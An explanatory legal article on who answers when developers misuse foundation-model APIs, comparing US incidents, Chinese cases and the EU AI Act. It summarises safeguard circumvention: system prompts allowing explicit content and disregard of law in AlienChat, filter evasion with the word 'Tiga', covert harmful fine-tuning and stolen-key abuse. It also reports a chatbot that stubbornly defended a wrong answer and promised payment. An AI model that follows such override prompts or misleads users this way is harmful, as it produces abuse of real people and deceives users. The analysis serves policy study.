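# Who is legally responsible when a downstream developer misuses a foundation model API

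## What happens when one company builds on another's model, and who could answer for the harm?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Training one is expensive, so most companies that want to use one pay for access instead. The seller is the model provider: the company that trains the model and sells access to it. The model stays on servers that the model provider or a cloud partner runs, and customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which their software sends requests and gets answers back. A customer that builds a product this way is a downstream developer, and the person who uses the product is the end user. (The word "provider" on its own has a separate legal definition in the EU's AI Act.)

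*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Downstream developers range from multinationals to individuals working alone. They can also buy access through intermediaries. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers companies that buy access to its Claude models through cloud firms and resellers, as well as the end users of whatever those companies build. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "recipient" for a person who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. A woman who finds a fabricated nude picture of herself online is a recipient in this sense.

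Misuse here means any use of a model that is unlawful or breaks the model provider's terms, whether by the downstream developer or its end users. Knowing what each party can do helps identify who might be legally responsible.

### One request, there and back

When someone types a message into a companion app, it goes first to the downstream developer's server. The server adds a system prompt, the standing instructions the developer wrote in advance, and usually the earlier conversation. It also attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The server then sends all of this to the model provider, where automated filters may check it before the model generates a reply. More filters may check the reply, which then returns to the developer's server. The server can edit or block the reply before the end user sees it.

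Developers control the model's behavior mainly through the system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, tells the model to assume that end users may not be able to see these instructions and that the developer is not following the conversation live. Developers may loosen some defaults, for instance to allow depictions of violence in fiction. The model should refuse other requests, such as those for sexual material involving minors, whatever reason the developer gives. OpenAI ranks instructions in a similar order, with its own rules first, then the developer's, then the end user's. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the Chain of Command. Model providers try to train their models to follow these rankings, but training can fail. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which cleverly written prompts overrode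 the safety controls of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Filters are separate software around the model. According to Google's *Safety settings* guide, developers who use its Gemini models can choose how strictly to block harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. On Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off by default because Google relies on the model's own training for most cases. Protections against content that endangers children are always on, and developers cannot change them. The adjustable filters score how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so severe but ambiguous content can pass.

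Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples, changes a model more deeply than either. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API until it acted on harmful instructions. In another, harmless training data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Microsoft screens the training data that its Azure customers upload and tests the resulting model before they can deploy it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new users on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027, although models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. As fine-tuning becomes less available at OpenAI, the system prompt matters more there.

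By default, a model provider can see quite a lot of what happens in apps built on its model. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, including in image generation, and these may contain both prompts and responses. OpenAI may therefore hold an abusive app's instructions, whether or not anyone reads them. But approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their content and they become responsible for making sure their end users obey its policies. Uploaded images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, and OpenAI keeps those for human review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious misuse becomes visible only across many interactions, and that the older safety checks for these customers looked at each interaction alone. To address this, OpenAI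 has an automated system that searches for patterns across requests and passes on only a category of risk, so its staff still cannot read the content.

The model provider's last resort is to cut off access. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI can block a single end user if the developer sends a scrambled identifier for each person. Otherwise, it can block the developer's whole account. The identifiers are optional, and the individual blocks it describes currently target suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, not fake nudes.

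### Four kinds of misuse

In the simplest case, the downstream developer wants the unlawful result and sets up the product to produce it. The end users may be using the product just as the developer intended. Chinese prosecutors brought such a case against the makers of AlienChat, a companion app.

A careless developer wants to build a lawful product but fails to take sensible precautions. It may release a photo-editing app without checking whether the app will undress people in photos, or fine-tune a model without noticing that its refusals have weakened. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends precautions such as requiring users to log in, attacking the product before release to find weaknesses, running outputs through a free moderation tool, and giving users a reporting channel monitored by a person. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value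 Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, calls this kind of carelessness reckless use. It recommends that policymakers treat reckless use separately from deliberate abuse, because documentation and guidance can help careless developers but do not stop deliberate abuse.

Even when the developer has been reasonably careful, an end user can exploit the product, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the filters miss it. The developer has the account details and can ban the user, but the model provider may see only a series of odd requests from the developer, an otherwise reputable customer.

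Harm can also come from someone using a stolen API key. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. More stolen keys soon appeared on a message board. Microsoft alleges that a network it calls Storm-2139 built tools to exploit such keys, that another ten people used the tools, and that the result was thousands of abusive images. The keys belonged to Azure customers who had left them exposed on a public platform. The requests were made under those customers' names, although they had not written the prompts or wanted the images.

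A thief can also harm the developer directly by running up charges on a stolen API key. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes a firm of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month with Google. In two days in February 2026, somebody ran up $82,314 on its key. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that, according to the firm, Google has not offered to adjust the bill.

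Real incidents mix these kinds. An end user's trick often works because the developer skipped a precaution, and Storm-2139 depended on customers' carelessness as well as on theft. The distinctions are still useful because a court will care a good deal about what a developer intended and what it could have prevented.

### Why no party has the whole picture

Each party knows something the others don't. According to Reed and colleagues, the company that trains a model knows its limitations and typical failures but not how people will use it. They say the company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically able, yet customises it in the settings where harm occurs, and that the end user knows the most about the use but the least about the model's weaknesses. Commercial secrecy prevents the parties from sharing some of this knowledge. Other risks are unknown to everyone because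 they arise only when the components are combined.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, gives the example of an employee who tells a company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the result as a crisis, a language model replies as if he were in crisis, and his employer receives a formal report on him, though he was only having a bad afternoon. It is hard to say which component was at fault, because each did roughly what its maker built it to do.

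Reed and colleagues conclude from this that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated business that uses the AI mainly responsible and hold the others responsible according to what each contributed, knew and could prevent. Microsoft, a large seller of model access, funded the research. The argument is persuasive for accidents like the chatbot's but much weaker for deliberate misuse, because the developer who wrote the system prompt knows what the product is for.

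The model provider's position is harder to judge. It cannot tell from a request whether the person in a picture exists or has consented, and it does not see where the picture goes afterwards, but every request passes through its servers. Partnership on AI notes that providers who keep their models behind an API can monitor and moderate use more directly than those who publish their models for anyone to download. How much a provider knows therefore depends partly on how closely it chooses to monitor use.

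The victim usually knows the least, because she has only an image and perhaps a username. Microsoft's investigators could trace many of the Storm-2139 images because the company attaches hidden data about origin to the pictures its AI makes, but a private person with a screenshot may never find out which model was involved.

### Four ways of having to answer

"Responsible" can mean several different things in law, and one act of misuse can trigger all of them at once.

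- **Criminal liability:** the state prosecutes, and a court can imprison or fine the offender. Prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended, and a system prompt can be evidence of that.
- **Administrative penalties:** a regulator fines a company, or orders it to change or withdraw a product, for breaking a rule. It may do so before anyone has suffered harm.
- **Civil damages:** the victim sues for money to make good her loss.
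- **Contractual claims:** one party to an agreement claims against another for breaking it. The agreement may include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's legal losses. A victim who signed nothing normally has no claim under it, and the two companies cannot sign away her claims against them.

The response to Storm-2139 shows that different kinds of legal responsibility need not overlap much. Microsoft brought a civil suit in Virginia under American computer-crime and copyright statutes, and also complained that the images broke its terms of use. Its investigators referred other people to the police for possible criminal charges. None of this in itself compensates the women in the pictures, because Microsoft is the plaintiff.

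A company that breaches a regulatory duty does not automatically owe compensation to people harmed. Suppose a statute requires model providers to give their customers technical documentation, and one provider does not. A regulator may fine it, but the fine goes to the public purse. A victim who wants compensation must still find a legal rule that gives her a claim, and must normally show that the missing documentation contributed to her injury. Some legal systems treat the breach of a regulation as evidence of carelessness, which helps her claim but does not by itself establish it. A company can also satisfy its regulator on every point and still lose in court because a judge decides that reasonable care required more.

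When a victim sues, her chance of winning depends heavily on what she has to prove. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She must typically show that the defendant owed her such care, that it failed to take it, and that the failure caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. Under strict liability, she must still prove the harm and its cause, and depending on the rule perhaps a defect in a product, but the defendant cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. This makes a considerable difference to a victim who cannot see how either company works internally.

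If more than one party is liable, the amount the victim can collect from each depends on the type of liability. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the whole loss from any one of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the others. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so if one has no money, the victim bears that part of the loss.

### An invented case

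A five-person firm with €200,000 in assets builds a companion and image app on a model provider's API. It rewrites the system prompt so that the app produces sexual images of real people. End users make and share these images, and the victims' losses come to €2 million.

The firm meant this to happen, but it is unclear what the model provider knew. The provider may have kept logs, received a warning from a filter, or received a complaint from a victim. Legal systems differ on how much those things matter.

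In any legal system, it matters that the firm is largely judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court would award. If it alone is liable, the victims recover at most €200,000 of their €2 million in losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a court also holds the model provider liable and sets its share at a quarter. Under several liability, the provider pays €500,000, the firm pays the €200,000 it has, and the victims are still €1.3 million short. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full €2 million from the provider, which then has a claim for €1.5 million against a firm with only €200,000.

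## Who is the "producer" of generated content in China?

In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public is responsible for what the system generates, much as if the company had written or drawn it. Under Article 9 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers "bear responsibility as the producers of online information content" (English text from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August.

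The wording is strict, but it leaves open who the provider is when one company trains the model and another builds the app, and whether a producer is liable for every bad output or only for those it should have prevented. Chinese courts have had to consider both questions.

### Who counts as a provider

Article 22 of the Measures defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including "through programmable interfaces and other means". Programmable interfaces are APIs, so on its face the definition can cover both a model provider that sells API access and, more loosely, a website that gets its pictures through someone else's API.

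The draft the CAC released for comment in April 2023 was clearer. Article 5 of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) applied the producer rule to companies offering chat, text, image or audio generation, including those whose interfaces "support others to themselves generate text, images, audio". That must include model providers. The final version drops the words about supporting others and moves the mention of interfaces to the definitions at the end. Perhaps the drafters wanted to spare model providers, but then it is odd that they still mentioned interfaces.

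The scope changed more, since the draft covered the research, development and use of generative products, whereas Article 2 of the final text covers only services to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A model provider that sells only to other businesses can therefore argue that the Measures do not apply to it. The argument is weaker when its customers' apps pass the model's output straight to the public, and it fails for any public chatbot the company runs under its own name.

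If the Measures do cover the model provider, it has quite demanding duties to act on its customers' illegal conduct. Article 22 also defines "users" to include organisations that use a generative AI service to generate content. A downstream developer would then be both a user of the model provider's service and a provider to its own end users. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers users doing something illegal must respond with measures such as warning them, limiting functions or cutting off service. It must also keep the records and report to the authorities. These duties begin when the provider discovers the illegal activity, so a model provider that doesn't monitor its users has less to act on.

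A model provider that is not covered by the Measures may still have duties under older rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated text, voices, images and video. Those rules took effect in January 2023 and cover "technical supporters" as well as the companies that serve the public. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation, both must file their algorithms with the regulator if they have the capacity to sway public opinion or mobilise people.

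The final Measures also have milder penalties than the draft. The Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) notes that regulators removed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). They also removed a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produced forbidden content, although retraining is still one of the corrections Article 14 calls for. Penalties now come mainly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes provide no penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The Measures don't give victims a claim for damages, so they have to sue under copyright or tort law. In those cases, judges have used the Measures mainly as a guide to what a careful company does.

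### Filing for models, registration for apps

The regulator's practice is more informative about the two companies than the definitions are. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second filing, for the generative AI service itself.

The CAC runs that second procedure on two tracks. A generative AI service normally completes a national filing, while an app that directly calls an already filed model, through an API or otherwise, registers with the CAC's local office instead. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, reports 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 and 435 for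 the end of 2025. Filings grew by two-thirds in those ten months, while registrations, which cover apps built on already filed models, more than doubled.

Each company therefore has its own paperwork to submit to the regulator, the model provider for its model and the downstream developer for its app. Neither can excuse missing paperwork by saying it was the other's responsibility. But the tracks do not determine how the companies share compensation, and nothing in the Measures makes a completed filing a defence to a lawsuit.

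The CAC notice also imposes a duty that could help a victim more than the filing itself. An app already on the market must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Someone who finds a fake picture of herself and knows which app made it can then find the company behind the model, but an operator who sets out to break the law has little reason to comply.

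A developer can register a service only if the underlying model has been filed, which also affects which APIs the developer can lawfully use. Under Article 20, when a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other agencies, which block it through "technical measures". A foreign model provider may therefore lose its Chinese traffic without any court deciding whether it was liable.

Companion apps now have their own rules. Han Kun lists measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services", meaning AI that imitates a person in conversation, among the regulations of 2026. One such service was among the 133 that completed national filing in September and October. The filing is for the companion service, so its operator has to deal with the regulator directly and cannot leave that to whoever trained the underlying model.

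### Ultraman in Guangzhou and Hangzhou

The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) had to decide whether a downstream developer is a provider. The claimant held exclusive Chinese rights to Ultraman, the hero of a long-running Japanese science-fiction franchise. The defendant ran a website, known in the judgment as Tab, with a chatbot and an image generator. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) explains that the site used another company's image model through an API, so the defendant had not trained the model. When a user asked for Ultraman, the site produced an image closely resembling the character.

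The defendant argued that the Measures did not apply to it because the images came from someone else's system. *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, an account by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the court rejected this argument under Article 22, which also treats a company as a provider if it delivers generative AI by connecting to another company's program. A downstream developer therefore cannot avoid the Measures on the grounds that another company's model generated the content. The court did not decide whether the model's owner was also liable, because the claimant had not sued it.

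The court treated the order to stop and the award of damages differently. Once it had found that the pictures copied and adapted the claimant's work, it ordered the site to stop producing them. The site had blocked the word "Ultraman" as soon as it received the court papers, but Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* recounts that users could get round the filter by typing "Tiga", the name of one of the characters. The court told the site to go further, until Ultraman-related prompts no longer produced similar pictures.

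To decide on damages, the court looked for fault. It found that the site had no complaints channel, had not warned users to respect other people's intellectual property and had not labelled its pictures as AI-generated. It tied each omission to the Measures, so the site's regulatory breaches counted as fault in the lawsuit. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), including costs. The claimant had sought 300,000. The judges took into account that the site had tried to filter content and that only paying members could get the pictures. They also said that overburdening a young industry would be unwise.

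The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the defendant had not trained any model. That is fair to the defendant, but it still has to keep Ultraman out of its outputs. A small developer can add a complaints form in an afternoon, but it cannot retrain someone else's model, so it has to use filters to block a character that the model can still generate.

In the Hangzhou case, users played a larger part in producing the images. The defendant, which the law firm CMS identifies as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, ran a platform where people could upload pictures and train LoRA models, small add-ons that fine-tune a base model, for instance to reproduce a particular character. Other users could then combine an Ultraman add-on with a base model to generate a recognisable Ultraman more consistently than an ordinary image generator would.

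The platform invoked China's safe harbour for online services. A service that hosts other people's material is generally not liable for their infringements if it neither knew nor should have known of them and acts once somebody complains. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains why the Hangzhou Internet Court refused this protection in September 2024. The court accepted that the platform had not made or distributed the infringing material. But Ultraman is famous, and the add-ons appeared on the platform's home page under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The company earned membership fees, rewarded users for publishing models, and stated in its user agreement that it would not review uploads. It started blocking Ultraman only after the claimant sued, which the court took as proof that it could have done so earlier.

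So the platform should have known, and the court held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement. The platform had to delete the infringing images and add-ons and pay 30,000 yuan, again out of 300,000 claimed. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the result on 30 December 2024.

The Hangzhou ruling fits rather badly with Article 9. If the platform were the producer of everything its users generated, the court would not have needed to ask whether it had helped someone else to infringe. The court instead treated it as an intermediary that had ignored obvious infringement. The ruling probably differs from the Guangzhou one because of where the Ultraman images came from. Tab's service generated them when a user typed the name, whereas the Hangzhou users supplied the pictures and trained the add-on themselves.

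A platform can also avoid liability. On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan district court in Shanghai decided a case about Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court held the user directly liable and cleared the platform, which had a complaints mechanism and intellectual property clauses in its user agreement. There was no evidence that the platform was at fault.

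Hangzhou is the more useful precedent for a model provider, which also supplies a tool that others adapt. A provider earns money from each request, as the platform did from its members. But the Hangzhou platform lost in large part because it advertised its users' unlawful output on its home page, which a model provider does not usually do. Hogan Lovells notes that the court did not divide liability between the platform and others involved, such as the developers of the underlying tools.

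### An AI that promised to pay

The clearest statement that fault matters comes from a case that involved no illegal content. In June 2025, a man asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did.

The claimant lost, and nobody appealed. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the judgment to January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates it to December 2025. The court held that the AI's promise did not bind the company, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's agent. It also held that generative AI is a service, not a product, under China's Product Quality Law, so strict product liability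 did not apply and the claimant had to show that the company had been careless.

The company could show that it had used the accuracy techniques common in the industry and had told users that answers might be wrong. According to the business news site Huxiu, the warnings appeared on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. For professional questions that bear on someone's safety or property, the court also expected a conspicuous warning at the moment it matters.

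The defendant had both trained the model and run the app, so the court did not have to divide responsibility among several companies. Still, the ruling that this was a service rather than a product would matter a great deal to a business that sells only API access. If other courts follow it, a victim will have to prove fault and cannot collect simply by treating the model as a defective component. Liang describes the courts as strict about illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy.

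### Prison for system prompts

Chinese courts have been much harsher where the developer wanted the unlawful output. The makers of AlienChat, a companion app that appeared in mid-2023, connected it to foreign language models without a security assessment or registration, and wrote system prompts to get past the models' restrictions. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) quotes one instruction from the court's findings: "explicit sexual content is allowed". Another allowed the model to ignore morality, ethics and law.

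By the time police arrested the two developers in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees. Investigators examined 12,495 chats from a random sample of 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats were spread across 141 of the 150 users.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit. Prosecutors had charged them with disseminating it, but the court chose "producing", citing the Interim Measures as making a provider responsible as a producer. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports the court's finding that the model would not have kept generating obscene text without the repeated changes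 to the system prompt. The developers' review mechanism checked only the background descriptions of the app's characters, not the conversations.

The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make the characters livelier, that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies anyway, and that users had steered private conversations in that direction. A defence lawyer asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would always produce obscene text. He also told the South China Morning Post that the charges held a start-up to a demanding standard, "especially since we didn't develop the base model". In the same article, *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, the law professor Yan Erpeng argues that the developers supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography, and that punishing the helpers is questionable when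 nobody charges the users.

The experiments would have been worth doing, since causation was the weakest part of the prosecution's case. The defence had a weaker argument on intent, because a developer who only wants livelier characters does not need to tell the model to disregard the law.

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court decided the appeal on 3 December 2026, changing the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material and leaving both sentences unchanged. Liu Siwei's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (Beijing News, 2026) attributes the result to a defendant's family, and *"国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案"二审宣判* (Yangtse Evening Post, 2026) reports a defence lawyer's confirmation. The lower court had accepted that private chats lacked the character of dissemination, but neither article gives the appeal court's reasons for adding it to the offence. By the end of the appeal, police, prosecutors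 and judges had used six different combinations of charges, though they agreed throughout that the developers were criminals.

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, has given fuller reasoning. Sina Finance's *游戏大厂前员工开发色情聊天AI获刑* (2026) reported the convictions on 9 September 2026, and Legal Daily's *"训练"AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) followed with the details. A former programmer at a large games company and five others bypassed an existing model's restrictions by rewriting system prompts and by other technical means. They added character cards that led users into sexual scenarios, and then an image generator. The service ran on an overseas platform from January 2025, produced more than 370,000 still images and earned about 170,000 yuan. The court sentenced all six to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

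The defendants argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. It held that the defendants had "substantive control" over the output, which made them its producers under criminal law. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, added that sentencing should take account of how easily AI inflates the number of images, and should distinguish closed exchanges from public distribution.

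Zhu also said that generative models usually come with safety filters and are not in themselves criminal tools. This reasoning helps the model provider considerably, because it implies that the criminals had to defeat the model's safeguards and that only the developer's actions made it a tool for crime. It would help less if the model had no working safeguards, or if its owner had known about the app and kept selling. Both courts tried the people who built the service, and neither had to rule on the liability of whoever trained the model.

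### Does "producer" mean strict liability?

Article 9 does not seem to make a provider liable in damages for every output. The Guangzhou court examined fault before it awarded any money, the Hangzhou courts asked what the platform should have known, and the claimant in the case about the wrong campus address lost because the company had been careful. Those inquiries would have been pointless if providers were automatically liable. The rule is better read as identifying who owes the duties, which a downstream developer cannot avoid by saying that the content came from the model.

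The word "producer" has a different role in criminal law. The Shanghai court used it to connect the developers to text that a machine had written at a user's request. But the court still relied on the system prompts to show what the developers intended, and the Yuyao court relied on deliberate circumvention. Prosecuting a developer who had merely forgotten to test its app would be much harder.

Still, the standard can feel strict to a small company. It can be ordered to stop without proof that it was careless. Courts also find fault quickly when a site lacks a complaints channel or labels, which many five-person firms will not have considered. The civil claims so far have all been modest, involving copyright or a wrong address, so the sums awarded over Ultraman give little indication of how a Chinese court would treat a model provider whose customer had ruined someone's life.

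### The invented case under Chinese law

Suppose the five-person firm and its model provider are both in China, and the losses are the same €2 million. The firm is a provider under Article 22, as Tab was, and it cannot blame the API. It has broken Article 4, which bans obscene content and violations of people's image, reputation and privacy rights. Because the firm rewrote the system prompt to get sexual images, its founders also face prosecution for producing obscene material, and the sentences in Shanghai and Yuyao suggest about three to four years in prison for the leaders. Prison terms do not compensate the victims, and the firm has only €200,000.

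Whether the victims can collect more depends on what the model provider knew. If the Measures cover the provider, the firm is its user, and Article 14 requires the provider to act on illegal use that it discovers. An unanswered complaint from a victim would be the best evidence against the provider. A warning from an automatic filter is weaker evidence because filters raise many false alarms, but repeated warnings about one account would be hard to explain away. Unread logs show only that the provider could have known, so the victims would have to persuade a court that it should have read them. The Hangzhou judgment gives them some support, because that court expected more of a platform that profited and had the means to prevent the harm.

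Under China's Civil Code, an online service that knows or should know of a user's wrongdoing and does nothing is jointly and severally liable with that user. If it ignores a proper notice, its liability covers the additional harm that follows. Suppose the model provider has no reason to suspect anything until the first complaint, when losses have reached €1.2 million. If it ignores the complaint, the victims could claim the remaining €800,000 from it, provided that the court regards an API as such a service. If the provider cut off the firm's access that day, it would probably owe nothing, and the victims would be left to share €200,000.

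## What must a model provider do under the EU AI Act, and when do its duties pass downstream?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that sells access to a model has duties about the model, and a company that builds an app on it has duties about the app. Duties usually don't pass from one to the other. They can pass when a developer retrains a model on a very large scale, or when somebody turns an ordinary AI system into one that the Act classes as high-risk.

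The Act dates from 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some duties and banned certain sexual-image tools. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models.

### Who has which role

Article 3 defines the roles, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes.

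The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what others call a foundation model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An AI system is the working product, such as a chatbot with an interface.

In a typical API arrangement, the Act treats the company offering the model as the provider of a general-purpose AI model and the downstream developer as the provider of an AI system. A hospital that buys the finished app for its staff is a deployer. One company can have several roles. OpenAI is the provider of both its models and ChatGPT, and a developer that runs its own app as a service may be both its provider and its deployer. A man who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of his neighbour has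 no duties under the Act, so other laws have to cover his conduct.

There is little doubt that the EU AI Act covers a model provider that sells only to other businesses, whereas Chinese law is less clear about such providers. The Commission regards offering a model through an API as placing it on the market, even if the provider is in California. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

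### Documentation for customers

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information to developers who plan to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

The provider must give developers enough information to have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties. According to the European Commission, this information covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, instructions for integrating the model, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider must offer it without being asked, but may protect its trade secrets. Some openly released models are exempt, but models sold only through an API are not.

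A model provider can meet all of these duties and still have a customer who misuses the model. Article 53 requires it to tell developers which uses it accepts, but not to check who they are or what they build. The documentation may help the provider later, because a developer who was clearly told about the model's weaknesses cannot easily claim not to have known about them.

### Misuse of the most powerful models

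Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. That threshold is a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. Providers must run tests, including simulated attacks, on these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

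These duties cover misuse, because Article 55 extends to risks from a model's use as well as from its development and release. But the risk must be systemic, meaning that it comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The risk of a model helping people attack power grids would clearly qualify. The risk of a single app making fake nudes of a few hundred women probably wouldn't, though a weakness in the model that let thousands of apps do the same might.

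The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duties of Articles 53 and 55 into specific measures. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The preamble to the Omnibus confirms that signing creates no legal presumption of compliance.

Under the Code, if a developer needs more information than the standard documentation contains, the model provider normally has 14 days to supply it. The provider's terms must forbid uses that infringe copyright. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must always examine the dangers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also consider other possible systemic risks, such as non-consensual intimate images. After release, it must keep monitoring the model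 and make it easy for downstream developers and users to report serious incidents. The Code suggests restricting API access to vetted customers as one safety measure, but this is not a general requirement.

### When somebody takes over a system

Article 25 moves duties from one company to another, but only for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive fields such as recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services, and safety components of regulated products. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

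- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the result is still high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company that buys a general office chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, even if it only changes the system prompt. Its duties then include risk management, record keeping and human oversight. The chatbot's supplier is no longer the provider of that system, but whoever trained the underlying model keeps its duties under Article 53 and, if the model is powerful enough, Article 55. A developer that builds its own recruitment tool on an API is the provider of that tool from the start, regardless of Article 25.

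The Omnibus spelled out that the original supplier must give its successor technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The supplier has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, so suppliers could easily avoid these duties. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical help it will give. Breaches of any of these duties can now lead to fines.

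They cannot do so yet, because the Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with the other high-risk rules. Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

### One third of the original training

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a developer who does it may become the provider of the modified model. The Act gives no figure for deciding when this happens, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer becomes the provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the developer only has to document its own changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

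Take a model whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The line is

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations.

Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. By a common estimate, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The developer would have to do about 1.7 million times as many to reach the threshold. Rewriting a system prompt involves no training, so it counts as zero.

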